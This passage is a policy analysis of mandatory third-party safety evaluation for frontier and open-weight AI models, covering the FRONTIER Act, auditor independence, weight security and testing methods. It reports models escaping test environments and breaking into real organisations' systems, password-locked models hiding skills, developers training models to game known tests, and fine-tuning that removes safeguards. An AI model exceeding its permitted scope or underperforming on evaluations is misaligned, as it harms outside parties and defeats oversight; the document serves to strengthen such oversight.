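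This standard is awkward for a testing lab to apply. A good lab can measure how far a model gets through a simulated attack, but it has no special ability to estimate what open weights are worth to researchers, hospitals and small firms, let alone to weigh that value against a small chance of mass death. A government can at least claim a democratic mandate to make that judgment.

The bill gives publishing a model's weights as an example of a deployment change that can count as a "substantial modification". The developer must then publish a transparency report before or at the same time as the release. The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment, including after such a modification, but neither rule requires the developer to wait for a third-party test before releasing the weights.

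The Under Secretary would write most of the conflict-of-interest rules later, in regulations due within 180 days. The regulations would have to require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and check their staff and leadership for ties to the industry. An applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and would lose the licence if a material change compromised that independence. The partner in charge would sign every report and certify that the IVO has no conflict of interest.

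The bill's most concrete safeguards apply to auditors rather than IVOs. Each "large frontier developer", a lower tier with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the same period, must hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. Section 5, which governs IVOs, contains no such bans, although the Under Secretary could add them. The developer still chooses its IVO and can choose another next time. It is also unclear how a firm whose only customers are AI companies would show that it is independent of the AI industry.

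The reporting rules are stronger. An IVO must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which leaves the developer less room to bargain over a finished report. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's plan is enough.

A more urgent procedure applies if the IVO determines that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, and the Secretary considers whether to issue an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, not when it first sees a worrying result, so an IVO that takes a month to reach a determination has not missed the deadline. The word "imminent", which the bill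 defines as "present or impending", is more open to dispute. The risk from a model that is still on the developer's servers may not seem imminent, even if the developer plans to publish the weights within days.

Sexton's main criticism is that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the June draft requires anyone, inside or outside government, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. The text supports this criticism, since the Secretary could stop a model during development but isn't required to act. If the IVO makes no referral and the Secretary does nothing, the release goes ahead without a decision. Once the weights are public, any order the Secretary issues may have no useful effect.

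Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO model, argues that lawmakers cannot write good testing methods into a statute because the technology changes too fast. It wants licensed verifiers to compete and improve their methods, with the government revoking the licences of those whose work fails in practice. A member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team, quoted by Capitol Releases, sees third-party evaluation as a quick way to build capacity outside the executive branch and to learn what companies do with models internally. But competition improves testing only if developers want rigorous tests, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may prefer the least demanding verifier.

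Fathom also wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The revisions Representative Trahan outlined on 19 November move in that direction. They would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reported. According to Politico's reporting, summarised by Lau and colleagues, they would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. The full text had not appeared by the end of November, so it is not yet clear whether the new version answers Sexton.

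Third-party audits may have a better chance in Congress than most AI rules. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates support the idea. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

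### Audit rules in Illinois, California and Europe

Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. These compliance audits are due from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the bill. Their involvement makes the requirement easier to carry out and harder to repeal, but it also suggests that they expect to pass the audits.

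California's SB 53 is weaker on this point. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by saying they were not involved at all. Another California bill, SB 813, proposed in 2025 that the state license private bodies to certify AI models, an idea close to the IVO.

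The European Union's code of practice comes closest to an external test of the model itself. Its signatories agree to use outside evaluators with expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and adequate information security. A signatory may go without an outside evaluator if its model is similar to ones already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

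That exception is realistic while few evaluators exist, but a developer that doesn't want outside evaluation has little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms. Signatories also choose their own evaluators, and the code binds only companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

| Scheme | Who must use an outsider | What the outsider examines | Required before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
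| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether framework, governance and mitigations keep catastrophic risk acceptable | No |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer follows its own framework | No |
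| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers covered by the law, from 2028 | Compliance with the required safeguards | No |
| California SB 53 | Nobody, though large developers must disclose what use they make of outsiders | Whatever the developer chooses | No |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | The model | Generally yes, with exceptions |

The American bill could displace the state laws. Section 9 of the July text would bar states from imposing new third-party auditing obligations on developers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of what the clause targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's November outline would instead set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws survive. This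 matters for open weights because Illinois could fill the gap by requiring a test before publication under the November outline, but not under the July text.

### How accreditation would work

Accreditation is a formal finding that a lab is competent to perform particular tests, and it is routine in other fields. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for the staff, equipment, methods and records of testing labs of every kind. NIST has run an American accreditation programme for decades, and it includes labs that test encryption products.

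Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant submits a written plan that covers its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them current, its subcontractors, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The bill does not itself require applicants to prove that they can find a dangerous capability in a real model, although the regulations could.

A practical examination would probably have three parts. The accreditor would first inspect the lab and watch its staff run a complete evaluation, since even a sound written method can fail if the staff set up the test carelessly. It would grant accreditation for a particular kind of test, such as cyberattacks or biology, because a lab skilled in one may not be skilled in the other. Then it would run a proficiency trial, in which the lab tests models whose properties the accreditor already knows.

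To prepare such a trial, the accreditor could make several altered copies of an ordinary open-weight model. It would train some copies in a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill and teach them to hide it unless the prompt contains a password. The other copies would lack the skill. The applicant would receive all the copies unlabelled, without the password, and have to identify which ones have the skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested models of this kind and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability, so a competent lab should be able to pass.

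A trial with more models is better at screening out poor labs. Suppose a lab passes if it finds the hidden skill in at least nine of ten altered copies. A poor lab that detects 70 percent of hidden skills would pass roughly one time in seven, since it would find all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, about 3 percent, and exactly nine with probability 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3, about 12 percent. With twenty altered copies and a pass mark of eighteen, its chance of passing falls to about 3.5 percent, while a good lab that detects 95 percent still passes more than nine times in ten. These figures assume that each copy is an independent test, so they overstate the trial's reliability if one trick unlocks every copy. The accreditor should also count false alarms on the clean copies, or a lab could pass by calling every model dangerous.

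A planted skill is probably easier to find than one that emerged unexpectedly in training. Labs would also learn to recognise the accreditor's methods, so the trial would need new models at least once a year. The accreditor could supplement the trial by having two labs test the same real model and investigating any large disagreement between their results. The accreditor would need to be at least as skilled as the labs it examines, which is a good reason to give CAISI the job, as the June draft did, or at least to have CAISI run the trials.

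The threat of losing accreditation has to be credible. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if it strays seriously from its plan, loses its independence or uses methods that the technology has made obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the IVO verified turn out to have unacceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That exception gives an IVO a strong reason to record its concerns. But disasters are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its licence for years, and regular trials would catch it sooner.

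Revocation is also hard to use when there are few labs. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained, and regulators had reason to hesitate before destroying another. If three labs can test frontier models for biological risk, revoking one lab's licence removes a third of the country's capacity. The bill has no rule for a developer whose IVO loses its licence during an assessment. A regulator could reduce the problem by suspending a lab from one kind of test while it continued with others, and by letting a government institute finish the work in progress.

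### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Accreditation can show that a lab is able to find problems, but whether the lab will report them depends a good deal on who hires it.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. State law required certain industrial plants to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

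Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose one, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these checks.

The researchers made the same kind of checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the reported readings sat just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down whatever number the client needed. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same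 period and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

AI evaluation under the FRONTIER Act would share the main features of the old Gujarat system: the developer hires the evaluator and might hire it again, and a short-staffed government relies on the report. In Gujarat, ordinary professionals gave false readings when clients chose and paid them, which gives reason to doubt that licensing and reputation would be enough to keep AI evaluators honest. The 80 percent figure is much less likely to carry over to AI evaluation.

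Random assignment works well when there are hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. The United States has perhaps a handful of developers that would need an IVO, and it may have only a few labs able to serve as one. A lab would know it was likely to be assigned the same developer again within a year or two. Some labs would also have conflicts of interest with particular developers, which would shrink the pool further.

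The Gujarat auditors also had a fairly simple task, since two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. AI labs may get different answers from the same weights even when they are competent, because the result depends on elicitation, the effort each lab makes to bring out what the model can do. Paying for accuracy is difficult when nobody is certain of the right answer. Paying labs from a central fund also won't stop an honest lab from missing a dangerous capability through incompetence.

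Repeating the measurement is easier with a model than with a factory, because the weights stay the same while a factory can burn cleaner fuel on the day of the check. If the first lab saves its prompts, code and fine-tuned versions, a second lab can rerun the work exactly and then look for what the first one missed. Repeat checks are therefore probably the part of the experiment that transfers best to model evaluation.

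The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. A legislature that adopted the central fund but let developers keep choosing their evaluators could not count on the same result. The safest course is to copy all the changes as far as the small market allows. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign an accredited lab with no conflict of interest, and a public body would repeat a share of the tests.

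### Dividing the work

A law can use both kinds of evaluator, most obviously by giving routine tests to private labs and classified ones to the government. A private lab could run the standard hacking benchmarks, retrain the model to remove its safeguards and check the developer's own results. Government staff are scarce, so a small team of cleared officials could concentrate on the few questions that need secret knowledge, such as whether the model supplies a missing step in making a pathogen.

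The two sets of results are hard to combine. A model might pass every private test but fail the classified one, and the developer might be told only that it failed. The developer could then neither correct the fault nor dispute the finding. The government could reduce this problem by giving a few of the developer's staff security clearance to see the reasons. Someone must also be responsible for the overall assessment, because moderate risks found in both sets of tests may add up to more danger than either evaluator can see alone.

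Another option is for private labs to do the testing and the government to make the decision. NIST and its Canadian partner already do this for encryption products. A manufacturer hires an accredited private lab, the lab sends its test report to the government, and officials review the report before issuing a certificate. This keeps the legal decision with the government, as American constitutional law probably requires. However, manufacturers in recent years have often waited more than a year for the official review. Although private labs added testing capacity, every report still had to pass through a small government office. A month's delay might be tolerable before an open-weight release, but a developer that expected to wait a year would have a strong reason to fight the law or publish from another country.

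The government could instead mainly oversee the evaluators. It would run the proficiency trials, assign the labs and repeat perhaps one test in five, chosen at random, plus the tests of any models that came close to the limit. This takes far fewer staff than testing every model. But if a lab makes a mistake and nobody repeats the test, the release of an open-weight model can't be reversed, whereas the Gujarat regulator could return to a factory the following year.

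The government should probably test each of the few open-weight models near the frontier, alongside a private lab that the regulator assigns. The private lab would give some protection against political pressure on the agency, because officials would have to explain why they disagreed with its report, and the agency's own tests would give some protection against a lab that wanted to please developers. Random checks would be enough for less capable models. Double testing requires more staff and fees, and it also creates another copy of the unpublished weights to protect.

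## Giving evaluators the weights without leaking them

To judge an open-weight release, an evaluator needs roughly what a downloader will have on the first day, which means the weights themselves or very deep access to them. Those weights need protection until publication because the evaluation might go badly. If someone copies and posts them during the evaluation, an adverse finding can no longer keep the model from the public. A leak also prevents the developer from choosing the release date and carrying out any plan to warn software makers first. Once a model is public, there is no value in securing particular copies, according to a report on protecting model weights by RAND (2024), a research organisation.

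Some of what the evaluator holds should never become public. If a developer responds to a bad result by removing dangerous material from the training data and retraining, the tested weights stay unpublished permanently. Evaluators also train the model as someone misusing it would, which can produce versions more dangerous than the original. They have to guard or delete those versions even after the original is cleared for release.

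RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both developers had given weights to outsiders early, as a developer would to an evaluator. Meta had given them to approved researchers and Mistral to customers.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that outside evaluators might get, each including everything in the level before.

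| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Tests this permits |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, with filters switched off; use versions without refusal training and versions from earlier in training | Question sets, simulated attacks, searches for jailbreaks |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune on its own data; change how the model picks each word; see the probability of each word and the filters' responses | Training the model to bring out suppressed skills; more precise scores from fewer runs; targeted attacks on filters |
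| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the model's internal state; compute gradients; fine-tune towards any goal it chooses; test the filters separately | Attacks on the internal state; checks for deliberate underperformance; custom training methods |

Gradients show how a small change to each weight would alter the model's output. Training depends on them, and an attacker can also use them to find weak points that would take far longer to find by trying prompts.

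The levels also set how much information and time evaluators would get. At AL1 the developer would list the topics it excluded from training, while at AL3 it would give a detailed breakdown of its data and hand over full internal test reports. Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, following the EU code of practice, and more at AL3. In practice they have had much less time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

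Charnock and colleagues wrote mainly about closed models. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers but treat AL3 as experimental, and they report that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. They worry largely about trade secrets, since deep access can reveal a model's design or let someone reconstruct its weights. A developer about to publish both has much less to protect. Everyone who downloads the model will also have AL3 access to it from release day, so an evaluator with less access would be testing it under easier conditions than it will face after release. A law on open-weight releases should probably make AL3 the default for the model itself, while letting the developer keep more of its training data and methods private.

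AL3 describes what an evaluator can do with the model but doesn't specify where the weights are kept, so a developer could let an evaluator compute gradients through an interface without handing over the weights.

### The hardware needed

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a portable drive the size of a bank card. Running the model is harder, because the weights have to be loaded into the memory of specialised chips called accelerators. Holding them takes at least 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

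Full fine-tuning takes far more memory. A common assumption is 16 bytes per parameter: two for the working weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for running averages that steady the training. A trillion parameters then need 16 TB, or 200 accelerators, plus memory for processing the training examples. Some methods use less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, which brings the total back towards the 25 accelerators needed to hold the model.

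Some models have well over one trillion parameters. The Next Web reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so on the same assumptions its weights would take up 5.6 TB and full fine-tuning would need 560 accelerators. Few private evaluators are likely to own a cluster that large, so most would have to borrow the developer's, rent one from a cloud company or share a public facility.

### Testing on the developer's premises

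Developers can avoid creating an extra copy of the weights by having evaluators work on site. The developer sets aside a cluster, disconnects it from the internet and loads the model. Evaluators pass a background check, leave their phones and drives at the door, and bring in their tests on a device that both sides have inspected. They run their own code, and someone checks the results before anyone takes them out of the building. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use escorts, staff screening and on-site review rooms for outside inspectors.

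When testing happens at the developer's site, the developer's staff could already copy the weights, and an evaluator would have to smuggle a drive past the guards to steal them. The tests are much more exposed, because the developer owns the machines and could record every prompt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a developer that knows the tests can train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. An evaluator might therefore withhold its best tests, and it would have to withhold classified ones unless the government had approved the building.

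If an evaluator's tests leaked to a developer, the developer's next model would probably score suspiciously well without anyone being able to prove why. Know-how can also leak from the developer to the evaluator. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some training techniques, and an evaluator that visits several developers might unintentionally pass them to a competitor.

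### A fine-tuning interface run by the developer

The developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators work remotely. An evaluator uploads training examples and chooses the settings, the developer's servers train a private copy of the model, and the evaluator sends prompts to that copy. Companies already sell fine-tuning to customers this way, so it is quick to set up. It readily supports AL2, and it can support parts of AL3 if the developer builds the tools.

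Only the developer's staff can copy the weights directly, but they can also read all the evaluator's prompts and training examples, some of which may be dangerous in themselves. The evaluator has to trust that the interface works as described. If the developer's software drops harmful training examples or limits how much the weights can change, the modified model will look safer than one an attacker trains at home. This is a serious defect for an open-weight release, because no such limits will exist after publication.

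The other likely failure is a stolen access key. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public AI models and ran up about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks (METR, 2026). METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use so much computing. A similar key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would have been far more valuable, but the thief could have used the model only until someone cancelled the key.

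Something similar happened the following month, when a group that included a contractor for Anthropic gained access to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, reports that the breach occurred in an outside vendor's environment and cites Anthropic's statement that it has revoked the access. If the group had copied the weights, revoking access would not have stopped it from using the model.

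### A locked-down outside facility

A government institute or an accredited lab could instead hold its own copy of the weights. The developer encrypts them and sends them on a drive or over a secure link. Staff at the facility decrypt them on a cluster with no outside connection and run whatever tests they like, including custom training and attacks on the model's internal state. Only results that a second person has reviewed leave the facility. When the evaluation ends, the staff delete the weights and every modified version they made.

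Sending a copy of the weights to an outside testing facility allows the strongest test, since the developer can't see the prompts or interfere with the training. It also permits classified work if the government approves the building. But the facility's staff, or anyone who breaks in, could copy the weights, and a leak can't be undone. RAND lists extra, less secure copies and vendors with access to information among the routes a thief might use, and an outside facility could provide both.

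Attackers already target evaluators. In May 2026, hackers ran a sustained campaign against METR, seemingly for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left some unpublished test data accessible through a public website. It found no sign that the attackers had used the flaw, but some output from unreleased models had been accessible. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired a security lead. METR was an experienced evaluator with a security certification, so a newly licensed lab could well do worse.

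The risk of a leak grows with each evaluator that gets its own copy of the weights. If the law requires a private lab and a government institute to test the same model, they should share one facility. This would also spare each of them the cost of its own large cluster.

### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, the developer and evaluator both send their secrets to a machine that neither can look inside. The machine's processors encrypt their memory and can prove which software they are running, a procedure called attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluation would work:

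1. One party rents the machine and starts it. That party can switch it off but has no other special power.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine records a fingerprint of it, and the processor signs the list with a secret key that dates from its manufacture.
3. Both parties check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on.
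4. If everything matches, the developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the tests, both encrypted.
5. Each party reviews the code the other wants to run. Either may black out secret passages, provided that these use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
6. Once both approve, the machine runs the tests, gives the results to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down.

In principle, neither side can copy the other's material unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire. A flaw in the chip or the software could also break this protection, and it would be hard to notice from outside because the machine might keep producing valid signatures.

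Trask and colleagues tried the method on a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators used private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and a separate set from Singapore's AI safety institute. This was a real advance on a 2024 trial that used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. The new trial still falls far short of what a mandatory evaluation would need. The model ran on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bits, and the evaluators only sent prompts and did no fine-tuning. Connecting many protected machines, as a trillion-parameter model would require, is future work.

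The evaluators in the pilot also had to trust Google a good deal. Google had developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the services that signed and checked the attestation. Some of its code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. An open-weight developer could avoid the problem of proprietary code, because people who download the model will need public software to run it anyway.

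Prompting models inside protected machines is becoming routine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models this way and lets anyone verify which versions it has approved. Training is harder to allow safely because an evaluator's code could hide pieces of the weights in its results. The parties would have to limit how much data leaves the machine and keep the modified models inside.

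The hardware may also not withstand a determined attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away and warned that they might need new chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, adds that besides protecting the running model, a secure system needs to keep prompts encrypted before they enter it and answers encrypted until they reach the right person. For the next few years, confidential computing looks most useful as an extra layer of security inside a guarded facility, or for prompt-based tests on smaller models.

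| Arrangement | Who could copy the weights | Who could see the tests | Deepest practical access today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Developer; an evaluator who smuggles out a drive | Evaluator and probably developer | AL3 |
| Developer's interface | Developer | Evaluator and developer | AL2, parts of AL3 |
| Outside facility | Developer, facility staff, successful intruders | Evaluator and facility staff | AL3 |
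| Confidential computing | Developer; others only through a flaw or collusion | Evaluator; others only through a flaw or collusion | AL1 |

### A security standard for the weights

A statute needs to specify how securely evaluators must hold the weights, and it could use the scale in RAND's report. RAND staff interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

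SL3 is the lowest level that makes sense for an evaluator, because SL2 does not cover insiders and an evaluation gives new people access to the weights. At SL3, an organisation keeps the weights in a few controlled places, requires more than one person to approve sensitive access, watches for insider threats, hires an elite outside team to attack its defences, and has two independent layers of security. SL4 also requires isolated storage, confidential computing where available, and four independent layers of security.

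Another SL4 measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the facility. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second, or about 40 pages of text, leaves plenty of room for reporting results. At that rate, copying a 2 TB file would take 231 days. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 58 days, about twice the length of a 20-business-day evaluation. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, and some thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The harm is probably smaller in an evaluation than in a commercial service, because testers can analyse bulky data inside the facility. They would still have to delete the weights on time, because the cap only slows copying and a thief with longer access could finish it.

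Some of RAND's measures don't suit evaluators well. At SL3, authorised people reach the weights only through simple software that makes copying difficult. An evaluator with AL3 access needs to run new code, so the facility must instead prevent copying at its outer boundary, with searches, disconnected networks and the output cap.

The law could require SL3 for any unpublished covered model and SL4 once a screening test suggests severe capabilities. A hostile state gains little by stealing a harmless model a month before release, but a lot by stealing one that is about to fail its evaluation. The developer should meet the same level from the day it gives notice, since a thief will target the less secure copy. Requiring SL5 would be unrealistic, because RAND judged it impossible in 2024 and the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026. The law should specify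 which attackers must be stopped and leave the detailed measures to regulations, because experts disagreed sharply about what SL4 and SL5 require and the technology has changed since.

### Containing the model during tests

Evaluators need to contain the model they are testing as well as protect its weights from theft. In 2026 several models under test got out of their evaluators' environments and reached computers that belonged to uninvolved companies.

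Irregular, a private firm that tests models for leading developers, ran simulated hacking exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular had left internet access on in an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and for most of each run the models treated what they found as part of the exercise. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Some runs continued after the model had recognised that a target was real.

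Anthropic found these cases only when it went back over 141,006 runs in July. Six were affected, the earliest from April. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had done similar things. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for the Muse Spark 1.1 incident that MacCarthy used in his argument about open weights, and an Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that the same evaluation was involved, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). One faulty scenario at a shared supplier had thus affected three of the largest developers. A law that sends every covered model to a handful of accredited labs would make such concentration more common.

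Irregular has security expertise. Its chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights, according to the company's page *Securing AI Model Weights*. An accreditor would still have to check its ability both to stop theft and to contain a model, because these are different skills.

Government testers have had trouble too. On 25 July, UK AISI began an exercise in which it deliberately gave models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found 19 events in which models exceeded the permitted scope, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models. The institute had told the models which systems they could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. Its monitoring caught the activity three days after the exercise began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

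The incidents were hard to find because they were rare. Software that watches for suspicious behaviour is also of limited help when every log is full of simulated attacks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But a single evaluation can involve thousands of runs. Anthropic's figure works out at about one run in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluation of 5,000 runs would have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one incident. This estimate is crude because four of the six runs came from the badly named scenario, and a sealed environment would have prevented all six.

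Banning internet access would not be enough. Irregular argues that offline tests can understate what attackers could do, and a facility's isolation can still fail. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into any outside company.

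A containment standard could first require someone who did not build the test environment to try to reach the internet from inside it before every evaluation, and allow the evaluation to proceed only if they fail. Evaluators could supply common tools from a local copy instead of an open connection. If a test needs the internet, the developer and evaluator should agree in writing on what the model may contact, and a person with authority to stop the run should watch it live. The computers that hold the weights should be on a separate network from the simulated targets, with only a narrow channel between them for commands and replies. Otherwise, a model that escapes the exercise might open a path to its own weights. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out, but the networks should still be separated.

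Time pressure may make mistakes more likely. Irregular does not blame its schedule, but it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time to check the setup or read logs. The 20-business-day period in the EU code would allow several days for both.

The standard also needs a notification deadline. Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. UK AISI detected its problem on 28 July and informed OpenAI on 3 August. Both did this voluntarily. A statute could require evaluators to stop similar tests at once and to tell the victim, the developer and the regulator within a day or two of detection, so that other labs using the same environment could check their own runs.

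## Testing what the model becomes after adversarial fine-tuning

Testing only the version of a model that the developer intends to publish can be badly misleading, because anyone serious about misusing it would modify it first. One of the biology tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The release version scored zero because it always refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that after OpenAI's staff trained the model further, it beat the approximate human expert score of 20 percent.

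In adversarial fine-tuning, the tester trains the model further, as a misuser would, and then measures the altered version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test of altered open-weight models in which researchers found almost no guardrails left. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model on harmless material.

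Tests of the delivered version still help people who plan to use it honestly. Gray Swan, a safety start-up, publishes such tests, including one in which attackers hide instructions in material the model has to read. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, these attacks succeeded 94.3 percent of the time on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3 percent of the time on the best closed model. A company that intends to host Nemotron itself needs that figure, but can learn little from it about what a misuser could do with the weights.

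### Durability and capability

An evaluator can test whether a model's safeguards survive alteration, a property researchers call durability or tamper resistance, and how capable the altered model becomes. A small, old model may lose its safeguards in minutes and still be no use to an attacker. A much stronger model might resist a cheap attack but lose its safeguards to an expensive one, and then be dangerous. Capability matters more for public safety, since weak safeguards on a harmless model do little damage. Durability becomes important when the developer's case for release depends on the safeguards.

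To measure capability, the evaluator first needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls this a pre-mitigation or "helpful-only" model and points out that developers often train for skill and refusal at the same time, so such a version may not exist until someone makes one for the test. A statute that ordered the developer to hand over "the model before safety training" could therefore be impossible to obey. A safer statute would require a version that answers nearly all harmful requests and keeps its general ability.

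Testing a helpful-only model shows what capabilities the developer's own training produced. A determined misuser could train the model further in virology or hacking, so the evaluator may also need to test a version deliberately made as dangerous as possible.

### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) combine a model's knowledge and its willingness to answer in one number. They define effective dangerous capability as the capacity to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, and they estimate it like this:

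effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Compliance is the share of open-ended harmful requests it answers instead of refusing. The difference between the product before and after someone removes the safeguards is the "safety gap". Two invented models show how it works:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability |
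|---|---|---|---|
| A, as delivered | 70% | 5% | 0.035 |
| A, altered | 66% | 95% | 0.627 |
| B, as delivered | 35% | 10% | 0.035 |
| B, altered | 34% | 95% | 0.323 |

Before fine-tuning, the two models have the same score because Model A has twice as much knowledge as Model B but complies half as often. After fine-tuning, A scores almost twice as high as B, even though the training slightly reduced A's knowledge. The safety gap is 0.592 for A and 0.288 for B.

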